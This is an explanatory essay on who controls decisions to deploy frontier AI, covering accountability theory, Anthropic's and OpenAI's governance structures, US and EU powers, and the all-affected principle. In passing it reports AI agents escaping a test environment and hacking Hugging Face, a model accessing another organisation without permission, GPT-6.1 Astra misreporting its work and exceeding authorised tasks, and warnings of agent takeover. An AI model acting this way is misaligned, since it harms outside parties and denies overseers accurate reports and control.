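# Who should have a seat in decisions to deploy transformative AI, and how those decisions can answer to people who never consented

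## What a deployment decision is and who is left out of it

Transformative AI is AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. A handful of companies, known as frontier laboratories, are trying to build it. They train the most capable general-purpose AI models and decide when those models go into use, who may use them and whether to withdraw them. These decisions affect people who own no shares in the companies, buy nothing from them and often live under governments with no authority over them. Most of the useful concepts come from political theorists, who were arguing about what powerful organisations owe to outsiders long before the technology existed.

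In an interview for the CBS programme 60 Minutes, the American journalist Anderson Cooper asked one of the people who make these decisions, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of the rival laboratory OpenAI. Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). The interview aired on 16 November 2025, judging by the date of its podcast edition (60 Minutes, 2025, *The President's Pardon, Anthropic, Chess Boxing*). The exchange spread again a year later, and the American conservative site Townhall wrote about it in November 2026 as if it were new.

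Amodei had just told Cooper that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few people at a few companies making these decisions, and that this was one reason he favoured regulation. Rogelberg reported that in February 2026 Anthropic said it had given $20 million to Public First Action, a political committee focused on AI safety and regulation. The donation makes the support for regulation more credible, but it also means that an unelected company is paying to influence who writes its rules.

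### From internal use to withdrawal

A deployment decision is a decision to put a model to use, inside or outside the company, or to widen, delay or end that use. The best-known kind is the public launch of a chatbot, which often comes late in a series of such decisions.

A laboratory can use a new model for its own coding and research before releasing it to customers. Anthropic's Claude was already helping to write 90% of the company's computer code at the time of the interview, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Internal use can affect people outside the company even when they have no access to the model. During an OpenAI test, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI code and data, according to The Indian Express'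 *‘We need to slow down’* (2026). This was a test rather than a deployment, but the distinction would have mattered little to Hugging Face. Anthropic has also disclosed that one of its models accessed another organisation without authorisation, according to CBS News' *Anthropic model gains access to third-party organization without permission, company says*.

A laboratory may next give access to some outsiders and not others. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) sets out the range of options, from a model known only to a few developers, through access by application or through the company's own servers, to files that anyone can download. A company can also stage a release, putting out weaker versions first and watching how people use them, which gives everyone else time to prepare. But selective access creates its own inequality, and *AI backlash is brewing* (Institute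 for Human Rights and Business, 2026) treats the restricted release of frontier systems to chosen commercial actors as a concentration of power. Suppose a laboratory gives ten banks early use of a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Those ten can repair their systems first, while other banks and their depositors, who had no say in the selection, have to wait.

General release opens the model to anyone, or to anyone who pays. Withdrawal reverses it, but only while the company still controls the copies. Meta restricted its LLaMA language model to academic researchers and others it approved case by case. Within a week, according to Seger and colleagues, somebody had leaked the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone could download them. Google held back the code for an image-generation technique because of possible misuse, but one outsider reproduced it in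 11 days. So a laboratory cannot reverse some deployment decisions, and may make them without meaning to.

### An agent that humanity did not hire

A principal is someone on whose behalf an agent is supposed to act, as a lawyer is for a client. The client picks the lawyer, says what she wants, can ask how the case is going and can move the case to another lawyer. The principal-agent model, as described in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005), takes the principal's preferences as given and treats the relationship as having failed if the agent departs from them.

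Heads of laboratories often talk as if humanity were their client. Seger and colleagues quote Altman, who wanted the benefits and governance of artificial general intelligence to be "widely and fairly shared", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who wanted the benefits to reach "all of humanity, ideally". But humanity did not appoint either of them and has no way to instruct or dismiss them. Those powers belong mostly to owners and directors, and Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect stockholders to object when a firm gains at the expense of outsiders.

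A laboratory may resemble a trustee, who uses their own judgement, more than a lawyer. Grant and Keohane allow for delegated power of this kind. A judge, for example, would betray the office by simply doing what the people who conferred it wanted. But trustees still receive their office from someone else, for stated purposes, and have to answer for keeping to them, whereas a company that writes its own mission to benefit humanity has conferred the office on itself.

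The same article separates two models of who may hold the powerful to account. Under the delegation model, those who entrusted them with power may do so, while under the participation model, anyone affected by their actions may. In a national democracy, voters belong to both groups, so an election satisfies either model. Beyond the nation, the two groups differ. World Bank officials consider themselves accountable because they answer to the states that created and fund the bank, while campaigners consider the bank unaccountable because it does not answer to the poor people who live with its policies. Each side is right under its own model. A laboratory executive can likewise truthfully claim to answer to investors, but this will leave the laboratory's critics as dissatisfied as the bank's.

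Grant and Keohane list seven mechanisms that constrain power in world politics. Four rest mainly on delegation: superiors discipline subordinates, states supervise the organisations they set up, funders cut budgets, and courts apply the law. The other three depend on a looser kind of participation, in which investors and customers take their money elsewhere, peer organisations stop cooperating, or the public thinks less of the offender. Firms face law and supervision in the states that charter them. At the global level they face only the market and their reputation, which constrain consumer brands most, such as Nike, the target of a campaign over sweatshop labour. Anthropic is a less obvious target because about 80% of its revenue came from businesses when CBS News profiled it.

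Townhall sees nothing wrong with this. It argues that no one elected Amodei or Altman and no one should have, because they answer to a free market that punishes bad risks and to a government whose job is to regulate the effects. It also argues that a society that voted on every invention would give in to fear and stop inventing. On this view, democracy should decide who holds power and how far that power extends, and leave the future to competition.

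The point about voting on inventions is fair, and few people propose such votes. The market half of the argument is weaker, because markets respond to people who buy or invest, and people who do neither have no such influence. As for government, CBS News pointed out that when the interview aired, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test for safety. Even a government that regulates well puts its own citizens first. Grant and Keohane expect democratic states to be biased against non-citizens, because elections make leaders responsive to voters at home but not to foreigners.

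They criticize the participation model just as strongly. If being affected were enough to justify a say, anyone who buys petrol could claim a place in the deliberations of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, and anyone affected by interest rates could join the Federal Reserve's discussions. A country's public consists of the people subject to its laws, but the world has no equivalent. In surveys of 70 countries during the 1990s, only 15% of respondents identified primarily with their continent or the world as a whole. These objections count against giving everyone a say in everything that affects them. They leave open whether some effects are serious enough to justify one, and theorists have drawn that line in several places.

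### Explanation, judgement and consequences

Finding the right people leaves open what it would mean for a laboratory to be accountable to them. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens proposed a deliberately narrow definition of accountability: an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist. It need not be the actor's principal; a court, for example, judges people it did not hire. A judgement need not end in a penalty, but a penalty has to be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information.

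Much of what companies and governments call accountability does not meet this definition. Publishing documents is not enough, because no particular body has to examine them. Consulting stakeholders is not enough either, because it collects opinions before a decision but gives nobody the job of judging the decision afterwards.

The Cooper interview had some elements of accountability. Amodei explained himself, Cooper questioned him, and millions of viewers could form a judgement. Bovens counts having to answer before television cameras as an informal consequence. But Amodei was free to decline the interview, and Cooper had no power to change anything at Anthropic afterward.

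An accountability gap exists when a decision affects people who cannot authorise it, question it or penalise those who made it. Most people in the world are in roughly this position with the frontier laboratories. They can complain in public, which has some influence because the laboratories have reputations to protect, but the laboratories do not have to reply.

Accountability of this kind can also come too late. Grant and Keohane hold that it always operates after the fact, although the prospect of a sanction can deter. They class a veto, the power to stop a decision alone, as a check or balance rather than as accountability. Bovens is less strict and lists a forum's veto among the possible consequences of being held to account. Acting only after release may matter little if the company can switch its model off. But if anyone can copy the model, a forum can punish those who decided to release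 it but cannot undo the release, so the people at risk also need some power beforehand.

### Wider access and a share in governing

Some companies would say they already include the public because they make AI available to everyone. They often call this "democratising AI", and Seger and colleagues found four meanings of the phrase. The first is democratising use, as when Stability AI offered its image generator as a tool for billions of people. The second is democratising development, as when more than 1,000 volunteers built BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. The third is democratising profits. Under a proposed Windfall Clause, a firm would bind itself to give away a meaningful portion of its profits once they passed, say, 1% of the world's economic output. The fourth is democratising governance, which means spreading influence over whether, how and by whom AI is used, developed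 and shared.

These kinds of democratisation can conflict. An AI tool for discovering drugs is very useful to a fairly small number of pharmaceutical researchers, and other people could use it to find new poisons. Opening it to everyone would democratise its use, but a public with a real say might prefer to license a few users and distribute the medicines widely. Seger and colleagues therefore put governance first, because wider use, development or profit-sharing is worth having when the people affected want it, and someone has to find out whether they do.

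Stability AI's case shows how easily the meanings are confused. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, defended publishing the company's models by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity" in control of the most powerful technology in the world. Publishing the models did spread control over them, but one company still made the decision to publish. As Seger and colleagues observe, Mostaque was not addressing who ought to make that decision.

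Consultation can also blur who has a seat. IHRB reports that communities near planned data centres often say companies consulted them but did not listen, and it describes the companies as gathering information without sharing power. To close the gap, a seat has to be a place in a decision-making body with a vote or a veto.

### Six people and eight billion

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, said on a podcast of 27 November 2025 that "we didn't consent" to six people deciding on behalf of eight billion (transcribed in The Singju Post's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!*, 2025). He was referring to a co-founder of one of the most powerful AI companies, who had supposedly said he would go ahead given a 20% chance that everyone dies and an 80% chance of utopia.

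The story is hearsay, since Harris had heard of the remark and did not name the co-founder. It has also become broader. In a version quoted in a February 2026 Daily Maverick column, Harris attributes the odds and the willingness to bet to "the very top AI lab leaders" in general. Six is also more a slogan than a count, since boards, investors and governments can all obstruct a chief executive. The complaint still holds, because even if the true number were sixty and the true risk 2%, the people exposed to that risk would not have agreed to it. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made a similar point without the odds at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that month, saying that the future of AI could not be left to "a few countries" or to the "whims of a few billionaires".

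Anyone who wants to build an institution on this complaint has to start by identifying who can release, delay or withdraw a model, because a seat beside people who lack that power is worth very little. Next, they have to list the people a deployment affects and decide what those people are owed when they never consented. Eight billion people cannot attend a meeting, so each group needs a representative who has a way to learn what its members want. The designers then have to decide how much power the seats carry and how to include people in countries that have no frontier laboratory. After that, they need a way to hold the decision-makers accountable and a test of whether the institution has changed any decisions.

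## Finding out who can release, delay or withdraw a model today

To find out who controls a release, a reader can take a particular model and ask what each person or body could do about it next week. Some can start a release, because nothing goes out without their approval. Some can stop one, before or after launch. Others can only inspect, by demanding documents, tests or access, or only advise. It also matters who appoints each of them and who can remove them, because a committee that can halt a release is a weak check on a chief executive who can replace the committee.

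The last use of a formal power can also show who is able to override it. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board used its right to dismiss the chief executive, removing Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with directors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recounts that employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. Four days later, they had brought Altman back and were forcing out most of the directors behind the dismissal.

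### Anthropic's trust, founders and directors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The directors must consider those people, but the people don't get a seat on the board. In Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*, a scholar of nonprofit accountability points out that the board of such a company decides how to weigh these interests. So it matters a great deal who chooses the board, and at Anthropic two unusual shares largely determine that.

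Anthropic designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds the Class T share, which pays the trustees nothing but lets them elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original plan, under which trustees elected one of five directors at first and would later elect three.

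The seven co-founders hold the Class F share through Founder LLC. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors, and a majority of the seven decides how to cast it. Any four of them who agree can therefore win any general shareholder vote. The seven own only about 10% of the company, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

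Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion. The offering did not change who controls the company. Public investors get one vote per share but cannot outvote the founders or the trust, though they can sell their shares if they dislike a release.

These voting rights do not include a right to approve a model. Suppose the trustees hear on a Monday that Anthropic will release a model on Friday, and they think it is dangerous. They can tell the chief executive, Dario Amodei, so, since they advise the company's leadership on major decisions about AI risk. They cannot forbid the launch, and they cannot dismiss Amodei directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. They can ask the four directors they elected to act and, if those directors refuse, remove them and elect others. The new majority could then order a delay or find another chief executive,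 but all of this would have to happen before Friday to stop the release.

It is unclear whether the board would normally vote on a launch. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus to defer to the board. The board does have a safety and risk committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the committee had two members at the time of an October filing: the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official. Most likely, Amodei or Amodei's staff decide, unless the directors step in.

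The trust's independence is also open to doubt. Its members include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and, since October 2026, the physicist Christopher Stubbs, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. The affected public had no part in choosing them, and the founders helped select the first trustees. Frazier thinks the founders' involvement could protect the mission or compromise the trustees, and calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

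The company has also kept some influence over nominations. Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules because the trust controls the board, so it does not need an independent nominating committee. The Standard reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

### OpenAI's Foundation and the conditions on it

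In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owns 26% of the company, but its control comes from a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation would keep that control even if it sold the whole 26%.

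OpenAI accepted these terms because the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could have objected to the reorganisation. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". For most of the world, the closest thing to a legal representative at OpenAI is therefore an official elected by Delaware voters.

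The attorneys general secured a power to stop releases for the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board. The committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even if the model is within the company's own risk limits. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also calls for a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On such matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' profits. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and receives what its directors receive.

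California and Delaware mostly oversee this structure and leave release decisions to it. The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission, or to the loss of its own right to appoint directors. Senior company staff must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter. Delaware gets advance notice of significant governance changes. Neither state's agreement requires OpenAI to notify the state before it releases a model.

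Most launches depend on the chief executive. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Foundation's committee can overrule that decision.

The committee has used its authority. Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the reorganisation, reports this testimony and Kolter's statement that the company did not push back. These delays are better evidence of the committee's power than mission statements are, but OpenAI has not published which models were delayed or what worried the committee. Outsiders therefore cannot tell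 whether it had found a serious problem or only wanted another week of tests.

The committee may be weaker than its written powers suggest. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. According to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors are also on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for appointing a second director from outside the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

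The attack on Hugging Face also showed that a committee that reviews launches could easily hear about a problem in testing too late. On 27 June 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a test the company was running, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. The people in a position to stop the test were employees, and it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee.

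OpenAI's written rules also cover internal use less fully than public release. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, applies to externally released models but only "in some cases" to those used internally. It commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. The risks it covers are cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, harmful manipulation and loss of control, so a model that put large numbers of people out of work would not trigger this rule. Its examples of severe harm start at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

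A stock market listing could disrupt the arrangement. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026 (Grinstein, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*) and is reportedly considering listing in 2027. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's appointment power and the committee's contractual rights will survive. If the Foundation planned to give up its power to appoint directors, California would have 21 days to examine the change, with experts paid for by the Foundation, but the memorandum does not expressly give the state a veto.

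### How OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

A frontier laboratory can stop a release that it had planned and wanted. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, at times misreporting what it had done, and had gone beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The timing was inconvenient, since the news came out one day before the company's annual developer conference, as Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* noted.

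Jain explained the decision to halt the model, but neither report names the person or body that made it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, doesn't identify them either. It describes safety decisions that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review and the Foundation's committee may oversee. Who made the decision matters because if the committee halted the model, Altman could not simply have released it anyway, but if he halted it on the advice of staff, he could have reversed the decision a week later.

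The stop may also have applied only to external release. Jain spoke of an "extremely high bar" for what the company ships to users, and neither report establishes whether employees could keep using GPT-6.1 Astra.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its work while Anthropic carried on, arguing that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that would call for a pause. Both companies may have been right about their own models, but each made that judgement itself, and no one outside had to agree on the standard for pausing.

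### Washington's orders and requests

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could take a model off the market. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which laboratories would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They came back on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis published in October, concluded that the result was a licensing system in practice.

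The federal executive can stop a release, and it can probably obtain a delay just by asking, since a company that has seen a rival lose two models will take the next request seriously. The public has very little information by which to judge such decisions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework did not define a sufficient national risk or a state-of-the-art model. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Export controls serve national security and foreign policy. They may also protect the public, but they give affected people no way to ask for a model's withdrawal or return.

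The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six company executives signed on 29 September, added no such means. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA, together with OpenAI's president. They agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment.
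2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that repairs happen.

A company that did all this would be safer than one that did none of it. But the accord has no legal force. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. None of the layers includes anyone who represents affected people.

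Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, which draws on a reported charter. The charter lists David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, as external participants.

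Everyone else is consulted at most. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) reports that Trump said the Force would "reach out to" consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure. On paper, this puts the companies on the same footing as the religious organisations, but the companies' leaders had signed an agreement with the president at the White House the week before.

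The Force can only advise. It has 120 days to report to Trump and the White House chief of staff on subjects including AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. It may also examine whether laboratories should be legally required to report security breaches. But some of its members have powers in their main jobs. Ferguson's commission, for example, can act against companies that break consumer protection law.

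American states mostly act as inspectors. In June, 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over user safety, child protection and data handling, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). California can also penalise a laboratory for breaking its own published safety framework, so the state enforces rules that the company largely wrote. Bills that would let a federal regulator block dangerous models were still pending in Congress.

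### The European Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the clearest legal powers of any government body that deals with these companies. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, published by The Next Web that month, describes these powers. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, and 3% of that is about $1 billion. Anthropic has just raised $81.3 billion, so it could pay such a fine, and losing the European market would probably hurt it more.

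The Commission also answers indirectly to EU voters, because national governments nominate the commissioners, and the elected European Parliament approves them and can dismiss the whole Commission. The chain of appointment is long, and few Europeans can have voted with AI models in mind, but it gives someone in Lisbon some influence over a body that can inspect Claude, which someone in Lagos does not have.

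The Commission could keep a model from European customers but could not prevent its release elsewhere. Its authority over a laboratory's own testing is uncertain. In October The Next Web reported that some lawyers thought a research exemption put such testing outside the law. The Commission may soon find out whether they are right. According to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on 4 December, it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after the hacking incidents that both had disclosed.

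### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Outsiders can judge a release only if they know what the company knows. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed a way to arrange this. Amodei argued that the industry had to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents would do. He concluded that within six to 12 months a more capable group might be able to take over much of the internet. By "pacing" he meant that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outsiders would confirm that they had.

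The plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with continuing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic immediately committed to this step, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the other companies. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

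Dave Karpf, who has long studied the manifestos of technology executives, replied within days in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei's worry is sincere, but observes that it was not strong enough to delay Anthropic's listing. He objects that a company head should not set the pace for an industry in which that company is ahead. Karpf argues that all three proposals happen to suit Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revise them when they stop doing so.

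Karpf's strongest criticism concerns the evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can fine a bank that resists. Pay is another problem, because Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn something similar, Karpf expects the money to come from funders with a stake in Anthropic's success. If they earn a fifth of that, Karpf expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic sooner or later. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

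Amodei already decides, or helps to decide, when Anthropic releases its models, and would still do so if the essay had never appeared. A voluntary slowdown gives legislators more time without taking away any of their power. The plan also relies on governments, which would impose the first step on other laboratories, support the second and negotiate the third. Amodei writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that slower progress would allow time for public deliberation. A public body could employ the evaluators and pay them from a levy on the laboratories.

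That is a good defence of taking the first step without waiting for a law, but it does not answer Karpf's point about enforcement, because a firm can withdraw an evaluator's invitation. In practice, the two disagree about whether voluntary measures lead to binding ones or replace them. Early signs favour Karpf. The White House Accord, which came about two weeks after the essay, included an outside evaluator but no legal duty to admit one, and the president was content to let firms police themselves. If Congress or a state required every laboratory, including Anthropic, to give evaluators access, most of the objection would no longer apply. The evaluators would still be inspectors with no power to stop a release.

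### The decision-rights table

The table gives the position in early December 2026. "Stop" covers both blocking a launch and forcing a withdrawal.

| Who | Start a release? | Stop one? | Inspect? | Who appoints them | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive | Probably | Yes | Yes | The board | The board |
| Anthropic's board | Could claim the decision | Yes, by instructing or replacing the chief executive | Yes | The trust elects four directors; shareholders, with the founders in the majority, elect three | The trust, for its four |
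| Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Only by changing the board | Advises | Founders helped choose the first trustees | Changing the structure needs agreement from several parties |
| OpenAI's chief executive | Yes | Yes | Yes | The company's board | The company's board |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | No | No, recommends | Yes | The company | The company |
| OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | No, but holds an approval right on safety | Yes | Yes | The Foundation's board | The Foundation's board |
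| OpenAI Foundation's board | No | Through its committee, or by replacing company directors | Yes | The Foundation itself | Nobody outside, under the 2025 agreements |
| Attorneys general of Delaware and California | No | No, but they oversee who controls OpenAI | Governance and progress on the mission | State voters | State voters, at the next election |
| US Commerce Department | No | Yes, through export controls | Federal access is voluntary | The president, with the Senate's consent | The president |
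| Super Intelligence Force | No | No | No, advises | The president | The president |
| European Commission | No | Within the EU market | Yes | National governments and the European Parliament | The European Parliament |
| Embedded evaluators | No | No | Yes, while access lasts | Their own organisation, with the company's agreement | The company can end their access |

Some entries are inferences. Anthropic has not published a rule on who gives final approval, so the first row is qualified with "probably". A listing by OpenAI could change several rows.

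A seat for affected people would carry very different powers depending on where it was added. A member of OpenAI's safety committee would share a written power to halt releases, and the Foundation could appoint one without a new law. A trustee at Anthropic would help choose most of the board but would not vote on launches. A member of the Super Intelligence Force would help write a report. None of these members would necessarily hear about a dangerous internal test in time to stop it, unless the seat also came with a right to be told promptly by the staff who run the tests.

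## Listing who a deployment affects

Designers need to know who a deployment affects before anyone can fill a seat for those people. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, argue that if a collective decision affects you, you should be able to influence it. Political theorists now call this idea the all-affected principle. Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, finds it in Roman law, in the Justinian Code's rule that "what touches all must be approved by all". Most of the disagreement is about what counts as being affected.

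Suppose a laboratory has built an autonomous agent very good at breaking into computer systems. It could sell the agent to anyone who pays, offer it only to vetted security firms, or not release it. A small clinic in Nairobi stores its patients' records on an old server that the agent could easily break into. The clinic is not a customer and has never heard of the laboratory. Whether the clinic belongs on the list of affected parties depends on the test the designers use.

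### People the decision actually affects

The political theorist Robert Goodin showed in a 2007 article that we can't choose who decides by listing everyone whose situation the decision changes, because who is affected depends on what is decided, which in turn depends on who decides. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, illustrates the argument with a choice between two options, one of which would change only A's situation and the other only B's. By this standard, only A should have voted if the first option wins, and only B if the second does, so nobody can draw up the list of voters until the result is known.

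The clinic has the same problem, because the outcome contradicts the list whether or not the clinic gets a vote. If it gets a deciding vote and uses it to keep the agent away from the general public, nobody attacks the clinic and its situation doesn't change, so by this test it should not have had a vote. If it gets no vote, and the laboratory sells the agent to anyone and an attacker steals the patients' records, then by the same test it should have had one.

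A purely causal test also has trouble with decisions not to deploy. If the laboratory keeps the agent to itself, a bank may go on using software with a flaw that the agent would have found. The bank's situation hasn't changed, but it has lost a chance to fix the flaw.

A court can still use actual effects to decide whom to compensate after an attack, but a body that has to approve a release beforehand needs some other test.

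### People it might affect

Goodin's answer was to include everyone whom any available option might affect. This puts both the clinic and the bank on the list, whatever the laboratory eventually does. But the list is hard to limit because, as Lagerspetz explains, anyone who spends a dollar or an hour on one thing could have spent it on something else. The laboratory could have used its computers for malaria research instead of a hacking agent, so people at risk of malaria have a possible interest in the decision too.

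Goodin accepted that this means we should, in principle, give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He conceded that this was impractical and proposed looking for workable arrangements that came as close to it as possible.

Lagerspetz objects that people wanted the principle for drawing boundaries, and Goodin's version draws none. It also doesn't identify the next best group when the whole world cannot vote. A vote of all Americans may not be a step towards a vote of all humanity, because it would include people in Ohio who have little to do with the hacking agent and leave out the clinic in Nairobi.

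A more usable version, which Lagerspetz formulates before criticising it, gives a say to competent adults whose interests the decision is likely to affect significantly. This excludes the most remote possibilities, but someone has to decide what "likely" and "significantly" mean. If the clinic's chance of a serious attack is one in 500, it is on the list with a threshold of one in 1,000 but not with one in 100. The laboratory probably has the best information about the risk, but it should not set the threshold because it has a reason to prefer the higher one.

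Goodin did not think it mattered if the list was too long, because people with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel one another out. On this view, if a decision affected 1,000 people and a million others also voted, the 1,000 would still decide it. Lagerspetz answers that people with little at stake often vote on prejudice, or on a wish to control how others live. Random votes also would not cancel out exactly. If a million people voted by tossing a coin, one side would typically lead by something like 1,000 votes, and a unanimous group of 1,000 would lose about one time in six.

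### People bound by the rules

Some theorists would give a vote on a law to the people who would be subject to it, rather than to everyone it affects. This is called the all-subjected principle. The American political theorist Robert Dahl wrote in 1979 that anyone bound by a government's laws has an unconditional claim to belong to the demos, the people entitled to take part. In 1989 he made exceptions for transients and for people proved incapable of caring for themselves. Goodin and Gustaf Arrhenius collect these formulations in a chapter of *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (Bowman, 2022) and trace the principle to the idea, found in Rousseau and Kant, that free people give laws to themselves.

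*Should Irregular Immigrants Be (Rapidly) Enfranchised?* distinguishes being subject to a law from being affected by it. If Germany required its factories to build chimneys tall enough to carry their emissions to Scandinavia, the law would affect Scandinavians, but only people in Germany would have to obey it.

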